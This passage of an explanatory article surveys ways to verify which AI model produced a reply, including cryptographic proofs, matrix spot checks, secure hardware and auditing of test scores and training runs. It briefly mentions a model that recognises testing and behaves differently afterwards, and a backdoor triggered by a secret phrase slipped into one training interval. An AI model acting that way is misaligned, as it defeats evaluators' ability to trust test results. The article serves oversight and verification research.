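FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, $1000 + 4$ rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two fours first gives $1000 + 8$, which rounds to 1010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, so they are much easier to use in an exact proof.

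These small differences matter because a language model scores every possible next token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which ranks highest. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point models matched the integer version's highest-scoring token at every position.

That sounds worse than it is. Suppose the two versions agreed on 98 per cent of tokens. A reply of 500 tokens would then match throughout with probability

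$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004,$$

so one would expect no exact matches among 192 replies even though the two versions almost always agreed. As Ticong points out, the result doesn't suggest that anyone substituted another model. It does mean that FlashProve can't give an exact proof for those replies.

A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer version, but that would mean changing its product. FlashProve also requires deterministic decoding, whereas many services pick tokens partly at random. Alternatively, FlashProve can apply a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the highest-scoring one, within set limits. But Ticong notes that such a proof doesn't establish how the text was produced. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 500 positions, there are $2^{500}$ acceptable replies, and a cheaper model or an intruder could have written the one the user received.

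Failures are a problem for confidentiality too. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, and this depends on hidden values inside the model, the customer learns something about those values from each failure. Song shows that an attacker could exploit this with enough queries.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, keeps the floating-point model and builds rounding into the relation. While the model runs, the provider records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. It then commits to the record, and a hash of the commitment selects some blocks at random. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the permitted rounding error. Errors don't build up from block to block, because each check starts from the recorded inputs.

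By default there are three groups of 105 random checks, and a whole group misses cheating on half of the computation with probability $2^{-105}$. A dishonest provider can keep trying new commitments in private, but even after $2^{64}$ attempts its chance of success is at most about

$$2^{64} \cdot 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

This guarantee only covers cheating on at least half of the computation. Reducing the threshold to 10 per cent would take 2,073 checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song accepts one half because the usual ways of saving money affect much more of the computation than that. Switching to a cheaper model, for example, makes nearly every block wrong.

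Some unusual cheats are harder to dismiss. For example, a provider could set the model's internal values for the prompt to zero above an early layer, making most later steps trivially consistent. Song estimates that in one 80-layer example this could save about 70 per cent of the work of processing a prompt, while little of the computation would count as wrong. The effect on reply quality is unknown, and FlashProve-Next doesn't claim to prevent this cheat.

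In tests on five models, about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows all fell within the permitted error, which is good evidence that the tolerance isn't too tight. But Song has proved complete replies with the full number of checks only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A lighter mode uses 153 checks, chosen with a random seed from outside the provider. On the same model, it took about 570 seconds per proof, roughly 103 times as long as producing the reply. Song also hasn't yet shown that the fastest version is zero-knowledge. For now, FlashProve-Next seems more useful for showing that proofs can handle ordinary arithmetic than for replacing FlashProve.

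Two other systems use whole numbers, as FlashProve does. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but hasn't published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports a limit of 16,000 tokens of context, compared with FlashProve's 1,024, but these are the company's own early results.

The other is DeepProve. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* presents it as the first zero-knowledge system to cover a language model's work from end to end. DeepProve uses the sum-check method, the one that caught the false total for "$x$ and $y$". When a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a table of weights $W$ to get $b$, the extended polynomials satisfy

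$$\tilde{b}(u) = \sum_j \tilde{W}(u, j)\, \tilde{a}(j),$$

so the verifier can pick a random $u$ and check one sum instead of the whole multiplication. At the end it needs $\tilde{W}$ at a single random point, which the prover supplies from its commitment to the weights.

### When the weights are public

Hiding the weights causes much of the overhead. But many customers use open models, whose weights anyone can download, and rent hardware because they can't run such large models themselves. Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick (which shares its name with Meta's model by coincidence) for these customers. The server does the matrix multiplications and sends the results. The customer checks them and does the remaining steps, which take much less computation.

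It builds on a method called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the server has to multiply

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{by} \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right answer is (17, 39), but the server sends (17, 40). The customer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, multiplies the first row of $M$ by 2 and the second by 3, and adds them to get (11, 16). Multiplying this by $v$ gives $55 + 96 = 151$. Doing the same with the entries of the server's answer gives $34 + 120 = 154$. The two results differ, so the customer rejects the answer.

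Combining all the rows takes as much work as the multiplication, so Merbaum and colleagues combine only a few. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a combination of 100 random rows includes it only 1 per cent of the time. They therefore first apply an error-correcting code, which turns the answer into a longer list in which any mistake affects many entries. If every mistake affects at least 20 per cent of the list, a random sample of 100 entries misses it about once in five billion attempts. The customer can use the same encoded weights for every request, because they don't depend on the prompt.

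This check is sound even against a server with unlimited computing power, and it adds almost nothing to the server's work. A laptop could use Meta's 400-billion-parameter model at 7 to 15 tokens a second, with every multiplication checked. The system converts the model to whole numbers, which made its text predictions at most 0.2 per cent worse by a standard measure in the paper's tests. In this mode the server can read the prompt.

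### Secure hardware and repeated runs

Companies that want to hide their weights can also use secure hardware, which offers some of the same assurance with far less overhead. A chip designed for confidential computing hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls. A customer who recognises the hash knows which software is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have this feature. Song puts the slowdown on an H100 at 2.9 per cent when it serves 64 requests at once and 15.4 per cent when it serves one.

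The customer then has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. An attacker who extracts a signing key can produce reports that look genuine. Companies also use these chips for purposes other than proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the chips can protect weights from theft and keep users' data private.

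The third approach is to repeat some of the work. An auditor who has the weights, the prompt and the random numbers that the provider used can run the model again and compare the replies. Rounding can make them differ, but *DiFR* describes a way to score how far apart they are. According to Song, this score almost perfectly separates the claimed model from one whose weights the provider has compressed to four bits. If no single auditor is acceptable, several parties can run the same model and have a referee settle any disagreement. This works if at least one party is honest, as in debate.

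| Method | Who needs the weights | What the checker relies on | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Provider | Cryptographic assumptions, correct verifier code, a genuine commitment | 72 to 94 times prompt processing |
| FlashProve-Next | Provider | The same, plus a limit on tolerated cheating | About 103 times inference on a small model, with 153 checks |
| Merbaum and colleagues | Provider and customer | The customer's own random numbers | Almost none for the server |
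| Secure hardware | Provider | The chip's manufacturer | 2.9 to 15.4 per cent |
| Repeated runs | Provider and auditor | The auditor, and honest records of each request | The share of work repeated |

Anthropic seems to have settled on a less demanding method for its own use. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that works on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also now signs all internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because its aim is to protect the token stream, which can be done in several ways. Signatures are useful against an intruder who tampers with tokens as they pass through the company, but they don't help a customer who suspects the company itself,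 because the company does the signing.

### Proofs about test scores

A proof of one reply extends naturally to a proof of a test score. Let $h$ be a commitment to a test with $N$ questions $q_i$, and let $g$ be a program that gives each answer 1 for right and 0 for wrong, using a committed answer key. The claim is that

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(q_i, M_W(q_i)\big) = s$$

for the weights $W$ committed to in $c$ and the questions committed to in $h$. Anyone could then confirm the score without seeing the weights or the questions.

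This is probably practical already for simple tests. FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100 for a test of 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. A company only has to do this once for each model, while proving every reply to customers would take dozens of times its normal hardware.

The tests that matter most for safety are harder to prove this way. Evaluators often give a model tools and let it work for hours, during which it produces far more than 1,024 tokens. They may also need a person or another model to mark the result. A proof can show that a particular model did the marking, but not that it marked well. It also wouldn't show whether the tested model had seen the questions in training.

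A model may behave differently in use than it did in testing, even with the same weights. Providers usually add hidden instructions to each prompt, so a proof about weights alone would let a company test the model with cautious instructions and sell it with different ones. FlashProve-Next tries to address this by committing to the hidden instructions too. A model that recognises when it is being tested could still behave differently afterwards without any change to its weights or instructions.

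### Proofs about training

Training changes the weights in small steps. If $W_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the next batch of data and $U$ is the rule for updating them, a proof of training would have to show that

$$W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B_t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1,$$

with commitments to the data, the initial weights and the final weights. Such a proof could show, for example, that a model learned only from an approved set of documents.

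This is still impractical for the largest models. FlashProve doesn't cover training, but if a similar system took 72 times as long to prove a training run as to perform it, a one-month run would take six years to prove on the same GPUs. Training usually relies on floating-point numbers, and small differences in rounding can grow over many thousands of steps.

Spot checks take less computation than checking the whole training run. The developer could save the weights at 10,000 points during training, commit to each set at the time, and let an inspector choose 100 of the intervals between them to repeat or prove. This would catch widespread cheating but would probably miss a single false interval, which might be enough to train the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase.

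### Auditors and international agreements

Anthropic proposes that regulators could use proofs like FlashProve's to ensure companies serve only approved models. A company blog post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), suggests the proofs could also help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions checking promises to devote a certain amount of computing capacity to a given purpose.

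The first of these uses is the most convincing. If a regulator has approved a model with commitment $c$, it can send prompts to the public service like any other customer and demand proofs. It doesn't need the weights, and the company only has to supply the proofs. This is an advantage between rival states, because the manufacturer of secure hardware may be based in one of them. Checking answers by running the model again would require one state to give its weights to the other.

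Promises about computing capacity are harder to verify. Song points out that a proof shows that the provider holds a record of a valid computation, but doesn't show which machine did the work. A company could do the computation at another site, or do it months earlier and present the proof now. A state could also prove everything about its declared models and train another in an undeclared data centre, because proofs about the declared runs can't establish that there are no others.

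Inspectors might approach this by accounting for chips. If a site has 10,000 GPUs and the declared work would keep 9,500 of them busy, at most 500 are left for secret work, provided the declared work really ran there. But somebody has to count the GPUs, confirm that the work ran on them, and look for other sites. Proofs could let a state keep its models and data confidential, but most of the assurance would come from these physical checks.

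### False answers from the right model

In all these uses, the relation specifies that a particular computation produced the reply, but the reply may still be wrong. Infobae gives the example of a company that certifies that an AI system approved its business plan. The proof would rule out a forged approval, but it wouldn't make the plan better. The company could also keep rewording the plan until the model approves it, then prove the origin of only that reply.

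Requiring the provider to disclose every request would deal with the rewording, but not with a model that is wrong the first time. Anthropic suggests that software developers could use proofs to show that a particular model had reviewed their code for security flaws. If the model misses a flaw and replies that the code is safe, $M_W(x)$ still equals $y$, so the verifier will accept the proof in about 17 seconds. It would also reject a correct warning from any other model.
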